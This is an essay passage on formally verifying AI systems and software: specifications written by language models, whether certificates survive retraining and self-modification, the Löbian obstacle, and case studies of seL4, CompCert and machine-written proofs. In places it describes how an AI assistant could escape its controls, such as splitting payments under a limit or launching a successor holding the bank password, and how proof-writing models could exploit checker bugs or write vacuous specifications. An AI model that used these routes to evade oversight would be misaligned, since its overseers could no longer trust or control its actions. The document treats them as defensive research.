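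In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. This uncertainty can give a machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose an AI assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that a manager wants an invoice paid. Paying it is worth 1 point if she does and −10 if she doesn't, so paying without asking is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3 points on average. Holding the invoice is worth 0. If asking subtracts 0.1 points and she answers honestly, asking first is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 points on average.

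Dalrymple and colleagues deal with an uncertain environment by considering a whole set of models, and a verifier can treat an uncertain specification in the same way. Let Φ be the set of candidate specifications. The certificate then claims:

∀φ ∈ Φ, ∀E ∈ M, ∀r ∈ Runs(S, E): r ⊨ φ

If the candidate specifications are limits of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 pounds, an assistant that respects the lowest satisfies all three. If one candidate requires payment within two days and another requires a second signature first, the assistant may be unable to satisfy both when the signature is late. The developer can then assign each candidate a probability and prove that the assistant satisfies as many as possible. If the candidates covered by the proof have a total probability of 97%, there is a 97% chance that the right one is among them, as long as the probabilities are reasonable.

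All of this relies on the right specification being among the candidates. If the candidates are all limits on single payments, for instance, none of them covers a large payment split into smaller ones. Learning from behaviour is also limited because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences. An assistant that asks questions can ask misleading ones.

### How people check a specification

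Nobody can compare a formula with W directly, because W exists mostly as people's reactions to particular cases. Engineers therefore commonly write down some runs, have people mark each as acceptable or not, and check whether the formula matches their judgments. A run with four payments of 1,000 pounds for one invoice would expose the first loophole in the payment rule, but only if somebody thought to include it.

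A verifier can help find such cases. The company might expect the rule to limit unapproved payments to a total of 1,000 pounds a day. If an engineer uses the verifier to try to prove this from the formula, the proof will fail, and the verifier can return a counterexample, such as two payments of 600 pounds on the same day.

Another method translates the formula back into English. In *claimcheck*, a tool by Amster and Baker (2026), one language model describes the formula without having seen the original requirement, and another judges whether the description and the requirement give the same guarantee. Amster and Baker also built a set of 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, labeled by whether they match. The judge seems to work better from the description alone, since also showing it the formula lowered its score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

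This method detects mistakes in translation but not loopholes in the original requirement. Translating the payment formula back into English would produce something very close to the company's rule, which already allows split payments.

### Specifications written by language models

Language models increasingly write specifications as well as code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs (2026)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced working annotations within eight attempts for 98.2% of 110 programs in the verification language Dafny. But test cases showed that some conditions on the output were too weak, even though the code had passed verification.

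Agarwal and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly. They gave AI agents 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and asked for a specification of each, without a solution. The agents could use the verifier and try their drafts on sample cases. The researchers then converted each specification into an executable check and ran it on hidden cases, both official tests and "hacks", which are inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs.

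The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models reached 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models 21.5% to 25.5%. The failed specifications omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. The hacks revealed mistakes that the official tests missed. A language model acting as judge overlooked 26% of the failures that the tests caught. The success rates may be too high, because adding more varied tests kept lowering them.

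The situation is harder when the program already exists and may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 faulty. They gave three language models each program and its requirement, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A verifier then checked the program against that specification. A faulty program should fail this check if the specification is faithful to the requirement.

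| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Faulty programs with a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 24.6% |

Few correct programs passed, so even a small number of faulty ones can make up a sizeable share of the programs that pass. If half of the programs a company checks are faulty, about one in eight of those that pass with GPT-5.5's specifications would be faulty, and more than one in three with GPT-5.4-mini's.

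For all three models, most of the specifications that let a faulty program through described what the program did instead of what the requirement asked for. This kind of copying can make a program easier to verify. One requirement defined a growing diamond of cells step by step, and a correct program calculated its size with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 repeated the formula as the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition closer to the original, and the verifier couldn't prove that the definition and the formula agreed.

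Wang and colleagues also tried a more elaborate procedure, in which the model thinks about the requirement before using the program and then revises its specification with the verifier's feedback. Across the three models, this raised the success rate from 18.5% to 24.3% on correct programs and from 25.0% to 29.5% on faulty ones. The results are limited because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, allowed the verifier only 30 seconds, and judged faithfulness with at most 40 test cases per program. The automatic labels also agreed only moderately well with human judgements on 50 specifications per model.

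Other experiments find that specifications tend to miss things. *Intent Formalization (2026)* reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection of Java projects. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast (2026)* analysed 1,652 errors in specifications for another verifier. It classified 94% as compile errors or practical errors, and the practical errors mostly came from not giving the verifier enough to complete its proof. Only a small fraction of the specifications were logically inconsistent. This is good news because a specification with contradictory assumptions can let any program pass, whereas a developer notices when a proof fails.

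Most of these experiments treat the written requirement as what people want. This is reasonable for a contest problem, because the organizers have usually spelled out every input and every correct answer. But the company's instruction about payments was a single sentence, and even a faithful translation of it allows four payments of 1,000 pounds. The most useful idea to borrow from Codeforces may therefore be the hacks. Before asking for a proof, the company could pay people, or use another AI system, to look for runs that satisfy the formula but that the finance manager would hate.

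## Whether the certificate survives learning and self-modification

Even if a specification has withstood such attacks, the certificate covers only the version the verifier examined. Developers retrain AI systems and give them new tools, and the systems now make some of the changes themselves. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes language models that train on data they generated and rewrite their own scaffolding, the ordinary code around a model that lets it act as an agent.

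### What can change after the proof

Suppose the company has two certificates. One is the proof about the payment gate. The other is a proof about a small neural network that flags fraudulent invoices, and that proof depends on the network's weights.

| What changes | Proof about the gate | Proof about the fraud network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through further training | Still holds | Needs redoing for the new weights |
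| Stored memory | Still holds, unless the assistant can write approvals into the log | Still holds if it covered every input that the memory can lead to |
| Tools | Someone must prove that the new tool can't send money by another route | Still holds |
| Surrounding code | Needs redoing if the gate changes or other code gains access to the bank | Still holds if the network's inputs stay within the range it covered |
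| Successors that the system builds | Covers only payments that go through the gate | Doesn't cover a new network |

New tools are easy to overlook. If the company lets the assistant order office supplies with a company card, the assistant can spend money in two ways, and the gate checks only one of them. The proof about the gate's code is still correct, but it no longer implies that every large payment has an approval.

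A successor can also fall outside the wording of the rule. The assistant might write a second program, give it the bank password and start it on another server. The rule covers only what the assistant sends, so it wouldn't apply to the second program. The company could extend the rule to every program the assistant starts, but it's simpler to keep the password inside the gate, where neither program can read it.

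A change to a network's weights doesn't always require a new proof. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) look for the largest connected region of weights in which every network satisfies the specification. If training moves the weights outside this region, their method moves them back, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or algorithm.

In the earlier network with two hidden units, for example, all six weights are 1 or −1, and an output above 1.5 counts as unsafe. As long as no weight changes by more than 0.22, the output can't exceed 1.22², or about 1.49. If training raises one weight from 1 to 1.4, the developer can reset it to 1.22 and keep the certificate, though this may undo part of what the network learned. In tests on continual learning and on fine-tuning foundation models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their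 method prevented forgetting at least as well as heuristic methods. But it can only preserve properties that someone can first verify for a network.

### A theorem about self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a function Φ on programs. If x is the text of a program, Φ(x) is the text of its next version and Φ(Φ(x)) is the one after that. Φ can be any computable function that always gives a result and gives programs with the same behaviour successors with the same behaviour.

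His theorem assumes that a program which never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and that its successor is unsafe too. It also assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program, q, into an unsafe one. The question is whether a change leaves the verdict as it was:

x is safe ⇔ Φ(x) is safe

The answer depends only on what x computes, so this is a semantic property of x. The property is non-trivial, because the program q lacks it while the program that never outputs anything has it, being unsafe both before and after the change. By Rice's theorem, therefore, no algorithm can decide the property for all programs.

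Gumbau Mezquita wrongly infers that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even when people know the present version is. In his example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification Φ changes each program so that it answers at most one input. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about every program that is safe now. The theorem's question is undecidable in this example only because the *present* version's safety is undecidable.

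A different construction rescues the conclusion. Take assistants that pay only approved invoices and keep the text of some program M in a file, which they print on request but never run. Let Φ replace each of them with the earlier payment agent A(M), which makes a forbidden payment once M has halted. All these assistants obey the payment rule today. Their successors obey it for ever exactly when M never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every M. (Because the assistants print M, any two with different successors also behave differently, so Φ meets the theorem's condition.)

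### Systems that keep changing and stay certified

Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that a system can receive a lasting certificate only if it has stopped evolving, meaning that from some point on all its versions compute the same function. He calls such a system narrow rather than general.

The payment assistant is a counterexample. Suppose it retrains its language model every night on the day's invoices, and no update can change the gate. Its answers keep changing and may never settle. Each new version combines the same gate with a newly trained network. The proof about the gate holds for any network, so it covers every future version. The proved property is again an invariant, this time across versions of the system instead of states.

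As with Rice's theorem, undecidability doesn't rule out a proof about one particular system and one way of changing it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if Φ can make only certain permitted changes, but says that this restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. He would presumably deny that the assistant is still general, because he counts unrestricted self-modification as part of generality. Under that definition, he concludes that nobody has a general method for certifying systems that may turn into anything. That's true, but it doesn't limit how capable developers can make the network behind the gate.

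He also points out that verification takes time, so a system that starts using each new version immediately will act for a while without a certificate. His remedy is to halt the system until verification finishes. Often this isn't necessary, because the old version can keep running in the meantime.

Another of his theorems describes a system that passes every test at every stage and is always unsafe. Version t behaves well on the finitely many inputs that the verifier tries at stage t, and badly on all the others. This is a good reason not to rely on repeated testing. But like Agarwal's argument about fast verifiers, the theorem only covers verifiers that look only at outputs. A verifier that reads the code could find the list of test inputs there.

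### Verifiers that supervise verifiers

If a system is too complicated for a simple verifier, a second AI system might check it, and a third might check the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that however many supervisors are added, the top one has no certificate. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss some violations. One that is equally capable is itself a general AI that modifies itself, so nobody can certify that it will stay reliable. He applies this argument to scalable oversight, which is research on how weaker or comparable systems could oversee stronger ones.

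The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a supervisor doesn't have to. It also doesn't have to be as intelligent as the system if the system must supply a proof. A proof checker only confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, which is mechanical however clever the proof is. The chain of supervisors can therefore end in a small, unchanging program that people have read line by line. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for checking proofs about machine code in which people have to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code.

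The objection is much stronger when the supervisors give opinions instead of checking proofs. If one AI system judges that another is safe, people need a reason to trust that judgement, and a third system's judgement is not a very good reason.

### Changes that come with a proof

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a method in which the host, the computer that will run a program, publishes a safety policy, and the program's supplier attaches a proof that the program follows it. The host computes a logical formula from the program's instructions, called the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program follows the policy. If the attached proof establishes this formula, the host can run the program any number of times without further checks.

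If somebody tampers with the program, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is also safe. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Necula and Lee used this method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* to let an operating system's kernel accept programs from untrusted sources.

A self-modifying system can follow the same procedure. Let C be a fixed proof checker. The system proposes a new version x′ with a proof π, and the next version is:

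xₜ₊₁ = x′ if C accepts π as a proof that x′ satisfies the specification
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ otherwise

If the first version is safe, the checker C is sound, and no version can change or bypass C, then every later version is safe. The persistence theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a safe program with an unsafe successor and there are none here. A sound checker is right whenever it accepts, which answers Gumbau Mezquita's objection that checking again after each change has no general guarantee of correctness.

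If every change requires a proof of safety, the system has to refuse some safe changes because nobody can find a proof. With neural networks this could happen often, since even the best verifiers leave many problems about image classifiers unsolved. A company that demanded such a proof for every retrained network would probably have to discard some good ones.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment, and a utility function u that scores the machine's future. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

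u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching)

When it finds both, the machine switches, provided there is still time to do so at the moment named in the proof.

The right-hand side includes whatever the machine could gain by waiting for a better rewrite, so the machine won't make a small improvement now if waiting for a larger one is worth more. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal. Some of the proofs may be easy. For instance, doubling the speed of a routine in the proof searcher is worth the short time it takes, whatever the exact utilities are. But the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful.

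The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but for the changes to be good in reality, the axioms also have to be true. For example, an axiom that the bank never carries out an order twice is consistent, but if it is false, a machine that relies on it could prove that a rewrite is beneficial when the rewrite actually loses money.

The machine uses its *present* utility function to judge the future. Suppose an assistant gets 1 point for each approved invoice it pays and expects to pay ten tomorrow. It could rewrite its scoring so that doing nothing earns 1,000 points. By the present scoring, the rewrite is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 10, so the assistant leaves its scoring alone. If it used the new scoring to judge the rewrite, it would stop working. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concludes that the possibility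 of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. (If that function is wrong to begin with, the agent will faithfully preserve the mistake.)

Coding agents that edit their own code use a much weaker standard than proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) explains that these agents favour changes that score well on software engineering benchmarks, and reports that an agent's score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement.

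### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine's new program may later rewrite itself, so a proof that switching to it is worthwhile has to cover those rewrites too. The new program will base them on its own proofs, so the old program needs some justification for relying on those proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

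Let T be a formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". An agent A takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build a successor B, which follows the same policy but is better at finding proofs.

1. From B's code, A can prove that B takes an action b only if □Safe(b).
2. A wants to prove that B takes b only if Safe(b).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b. In words, if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.

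Although A relies on T all the time, T can supply the missing step only for actions that it already proves safe. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □P → P (if P is provable in T, then P is true), then T proves P. If T supplied the step for every action, it would therefore also prove that emptying the company's account is safe.

Löb's proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
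- T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- T proves □P → □□P.

It also uses Gödel's method for writing self-referential sentences, which gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → P). Suppose T proves □P → P.

1. T proves L → (□L → P). By the first two facts, T then proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. By the third fact, □L implies □□L. So T proves □L → □P.
3. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
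5. By the first fact, T proves □L. By line 3, T therefore proves P.

A could still prove each of B's possible actions safe, but it would have to do all of B's reasoning in advance, which is hopeless if B is much more intelligent. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns this case. An agent that can't foresee what a smarter successor will do needs general grounds for trusting the successor's reasoning.

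### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is a series of formal systems. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then trust a successor that uses T₉₉. But every successor has to reason in a weaker system than its builder, so the systems eventually run out. With a new successor each week, 100 systems would last less than two years.

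Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discussed technical methods that let an agent approve a successor with the same formal system. In one, the system contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The agent may infer a statement about κ − 1 from a proof of the same statement about κ. If the successor's proofs establish that nothing goes wrong for κ steps, the agent can conclude that nothing goes wrong for κ − 1 steps. They considered the underlying problem only partly solved and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which successors to approve. Some researchers now hope that such an agent can avoid the obstacle, because it needs only a high probability that a successor's reasoning is reliable.

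A fixed proof checker avoids it more simply. For each update, the checker requires a proof about what the new version does, and this proof doesn't have to mention whether T is reliable. People decided to trust T when they installed the checker. The argument that all later versions are safe depends on that trust, but people make the argument once, from outside T, and no version of the system has to repeat it.

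The system can even replace its checker with a faster one, if it first proves to the old checker that the new one accepts only what the old one would accept. But it can't justify a move to a stronger formal system in this way, because T can't prove that everything the stronger system proves is true. This limit doesn't matter for an assistant that pays a company's invoices, but it does for a system that is supposed to redesign everything about itself, including the standard by which it accepts changes.

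### Weekly updates

A company that updates its assistant every week has to make verification part of each release. Suppose a full verification takes ten days. A single verifier can then finish about 36 of the year's 52 releases, and the company has to skip the rest. Several verifiers working in parallel could certify all 52, but each certificate would still arrive ten days after the release was ready.

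The company can divide the proof so that most of it survives each update. For the payment rule, the weekly check could establish that the gate's code is identical to the certified version, that nothing except the gate has the bank password, and that no new tool can spend money by another route. The language model can change completely without affecting any of these. For the fraud network, the company can keep the weights inside a certified region and run a full verification only when training has to move them outside it. Each certificate should also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and weights it covers, so that the company's computers can block anything else from running.

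Some updates are too urgent to wait for a new proof. If someone finds a way to break into the assistant, the certified version has a known vulnerability, perhaps because the environment model used in the proof left out that kind of attack. The company can switch off the affected part until the proof for the repaired version is ready, or install the repair without a proof and accept the risk.

Checking a new version against the old specification may also miss risks that the update introduces. If the assistant gains the ability to sign contracts, the payment rule can still hold while the assistant commits the company to a million pounds of purchases. The specification therefore needs review when the assistant gains a new ability, before anyone redoes the proof.

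The assumptions behind the proofs can accumulate as well. Suppose each weekly release adds a new assumption about the environment that has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. After a year, the chance that at least one of the 52 assumptions is false is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. If all 52 proofs instead rely on the same assumption, the chance stays at 1%. The company should therefore prefer updates whose proofs use the old assumptions, even if those proofs are longer.

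## How guarantees about verified software have held up

The payment assistant is an invented example, so it has no track record. But verified compilers and operating system kernels have existed for well over a decade. People other than their developers have attacked, tested and reviewed them, and the faults they found show which premises of a guarantee tend to be false.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the memory and the hardware, and stops programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 a team of researchers in Australia finished a proof about a small kernel called seL4. They wrote a specification of what every call to the kernel should do. Then they proved, in a form that a computer could check, that the kernel's C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow:

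Runs(C code) ⊆ Runs(specification)

If no run of the specification reaches a certain bad state, no run of the code does either. The proof also rules out many ordinary programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

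The team published a list of the proof's assumptions, which in 2009 included the correctness of the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the kernel's startup code, and the hardware. The researchers later removed the compiler from the list for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code, but they couldn't do the same for the hardware. In 2018 other researchers published Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The seL4 proof depended on the processor enforcing its own memory protection, so it didn't rule out Meltdown, and the developers had to add a workaround for the affected machines.

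Software of this kind has done well against human attackers. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes an experiment in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used formal methods to build flight control software for a helicopter and invited expert hackers to break in. They tried repeatedly and never gained control, although experienced hackers with direct access to a system almost always find a way in. Like any test, the experiment covers only the attacks those hackers tried.

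### The CompCert compiler

If the company proves its payment gate correct in C, it also needs a compiler that translates the C faithfully into processor instructions. A single mistranslated comparison could let every large payment through. CompCert is a C compiler that has been proved not to make such mistakes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's proof had taken about three person-years by 2009.

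Suppose that CompCert translates a source program S into a target program T. If S never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, the theorem guarantees that

Behaviours(T) ⊆ Behaviours(S)

The condition on S excludes some programs. For example, reading past the end of an array is undefined in C, so the theorem does not cover a payment gate that does this.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results, and if the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers.

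They found a few bugs in CompCert too, but none in the verified translation itself. One was in the front end, which reads the C source and which the proof didn't cover at the time. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on the number an instruction can hold. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that doesn't exist, but the assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version of CompCert and found no mistranslations. They found mistranslations in every other compiler they tested.

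The comparison slightly favors CompCert, because GCC and LLVM are much larger and optimize more aggressively. Even so, the result is about as good as anyone could hope for, since all the remaining bugs were in places that the theorem didn't cover or described wrongly.

### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree on shared data even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three that other researchers had verified: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. By reviewing the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs:

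| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the clients | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the first row came from errors in the environment model. The proofs relied on assumptions about the surrounding code and the network that turned out to be false. In one case, a network packet that arrived twice could make the stored data inconsistent. This is the same kind of failure as the bank that pays an invoice twice.

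The specification bugs are easy to overlook because the proof succeeds. One specification omitted the requirement that the system carry out each client's request exactly once, so the proof didn't establish that it would. The bugs in the tools are perhaps more alarming. Because of one such bug, the program that managed the verification could report success when the prover had crashed, so a developer could have been told that unverified code was verified.

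All 16 bugs fall under false assumptions in the error budget from the earlier section on the environment, so a stronger proof of the protocols would have removed none of them. The numbers don't give a failure rate for verified software in general, because three research prototypes are a small sample and their developers had probably spent much less effort on the unverified code than a company would on a product.

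Fonseca and colleagues responded by building a toolkit to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, gives similar advice in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Proofs can eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so testers can concentrate on the rest. Cryspen has also begun rewriting its documentation to make such limits clearer.

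The parts of the payment assistant to test would be the code that reads the log and the code that sends orders to the bank. If the log-reading code misreads a line as an approval, the gate lets through a payment that nobody approved, which the proof allows.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a certificate to hold but has no proof of its own. It always includes the program that checks the proof. For seL4 and CompCert, it also includes the hardware and the formal descriptions of programming languages and processors.

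Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past the checker, because the checker is a small amount of code that is itself verified. Lean, a popular language for machine-checked proofs, has nevertheless had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The remedy is to have several versions of the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each logical step. Programmers have written these versions in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Mathematicians already rely on this kind of checking for proofs that nobody can read. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he provided about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the organization that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

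Checker bugs matter more when an AI system writes the proofs. A mathematician who makes a mistake is unlikely to make the one the checker misses. But developers train AI systems by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, so a system that stumbled on a checker bug would be rewarded for using it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people who discuss new Lean proofs now consider whether a proof exploits such a bug, and that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate proofs.

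A correct checker can also accept a proof that establishes less than its readers think. Lean lets users declare axioms, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. A user could declare the statement that needed proving as an axiom, and the proof would then take one line. This is easy to discover, but only if someone has Lean list the axioms that the theorem relies on.

The Ethereum Foundation examined one such project, SP1, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor, a type of processor with a simple, open design. SP1's developers had announced a formal verification in Lean, and the foundation compared the announcement with the axioms and theorems in the code. Some of the announced assumptions were standard, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel and of the translation of the official RISC-V specification. The developers also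 made nonstandard assumptions. They had verified separate components of SP1, called chips, and assumed that the mechanism that binds the statements about different chips together was correct. They also assumed memory consistency, which roughly means that reading from memory returns the last value written there. The developers stated these assumptions openly, but someone who read only that SP1 was "formally verified" would probably not have guessed them.

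### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs like seL4's were too expensive for all but a few small and important programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an attempt to change this. Anthropic's researchers worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

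Each of these libraries already has small test programs that pass input to some of its functions. Claude turned the tests into mathematical specifications. Instead of checking that a function doesn't crash on the inputs that the fuzzer happens to try, the new specification has the form:

∀x ∈ X: running the function on x does not crash

X is the set of inputs the specification allows. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 such entry points, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them. When a proof failed because of a bug, Claude could repair the library and write a proof for the repaired version.

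The proofs apply to the compiled RISC-V instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Nearly everyone also agrees that a program that opens images should not crash, so there is no obvious need to debate the requirement. This is one reason the property suits verification on a large scale.

RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that the project uncovered hundreds of hidden errors, some of which conventional testing had missed for years. One was a counter in a decompression routine that could fall below zero and make the program write outside its memory. Another was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A third, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The number of possible inputs of that size has about 154 million digits, so a fuzzer would need a lot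 of luck or a good hint to find the right one. A proof attempt can expose such a case because it has to consider every size the specification allows.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for the project, while Keles puts the figure at a billion. At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. The comparison is crude, because machine-written proofs may be much longer than they need to be, and proving that a function doesn't crash is easier than proving that it does everything right. Still, no human team would have attempted the project. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to reduce the cost of verifying critical components considerably.

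The study's proofs cover only programs that run in a single thread, meaning they do one thing at a time, and that contain all the library code they use. The programs run on a RISC-V processor in a modelled Linux environment. Anthropic also stresses that verified software can still have bugs, because each proof covers only particular properties and inputs, under particular assumptions.

In practice, this leaves out a good deal. A web server that uses one of these libraries probably runs on an Intel, AMD or ARM processor, whose instructions Claude's proofs don't cover, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. Removing the bugs still helps that server, since most of them are presumably in the source code. A decompression function could also return the wrong file every time and still satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes.

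### Keles's objection

Keles agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream and says he is very optimistic about it, but he doesn't feel much confidence when told that a system is formally verified. He can confirm a reported bug by reading the report. A proof is a claim about *all* inputs, and one mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can make it worthless. Working on compiled code removes the compiler and the differences between programming languages from the list of things to trust. He considers the remaining list huge, since it still includes a model of the processor and one of how Linux runs a program.

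Keles also argues that when researchers announced that seL4 or CompCert was verified, others assumed the theorem was not trivial, because the work had taken years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Reviewers examined these projects closely, and other teams built further verified systems on top of them. That process can't keep up if AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is his rough guess. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead specify which properties they have proved and what they have assumed.

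*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this worry. Language models wrote specifications and proofs for software that runs AI agents. In some runs, the model that wrote the specification could see the program's code. It left empty a field that should have recorded one of the agent's important actions, so the rule about that field was true only because it applied to nothing. The verifier accepted the result, and so did three automatic checks designed to catch bad specifications.

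Testing still can't show that a system has no bugs, and Keles is objecting to accepting a proof without reading the theorem. The payment gate's theorem fits on one line, and the finance manager could understand it with some help. But the specification for a library with hundreds of functions might be as long as the code, and people would need some of the methods described earlier to check it.

### What cheaper proofs change for AI systems

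Kleppmann draws the most optimistic conclusion. As AI systems write more code, he would rather have them prove it correct than have people review it, and if they could, he would prefer their code to handwritten code. Cheap proofs would also help the company that updates its assistant every week, since it could redo the proof about the gate whenever someone changed the gate. A company could also reasonably demand proofs for ordinary business software, which nobody would have considered at the price of seL4.

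Someone still has to decide what to prove. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes startups and AI laboratories that hope to verify the world's software, and notes that they first need a specification of how each program should behave. Even with a specification, designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the program. Making proofs easier to produce also does little to reduce the chance that an assumption about the environment is false.

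For some software, good specifications already exist. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure use. Published standards define exactly which output each algorithm must produce, and Microsoft's engineers derive the formal specification from them. The programming language also has precise rules for what each line of code does, so the verifier can compare the code's behavior with the specification.

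A neural network's weights have an exact meaning as arithmetic, so anyone can calculate what the network outputs for a given input. But no standard defines what an honest assistant should output in every conversation, and there is no accepted way to describe a network's weights in terms of honesty, loyalty or any other value. Even a machine that could prove any true theorem would not solve this problem, because someone would still have to state the theorem.

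The software around the model is easier to verify than the model itself. Moon and Varshney verified a small framework for AI agents. Their proof allows the model to choose any action, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

#### Hatfield-Dodds's three objections

Hatfield-Dodds criticized such hopes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), two years before Anthropic's study. He maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users. He likes formal verification but thinks some AI safety papers overstate what it can do.

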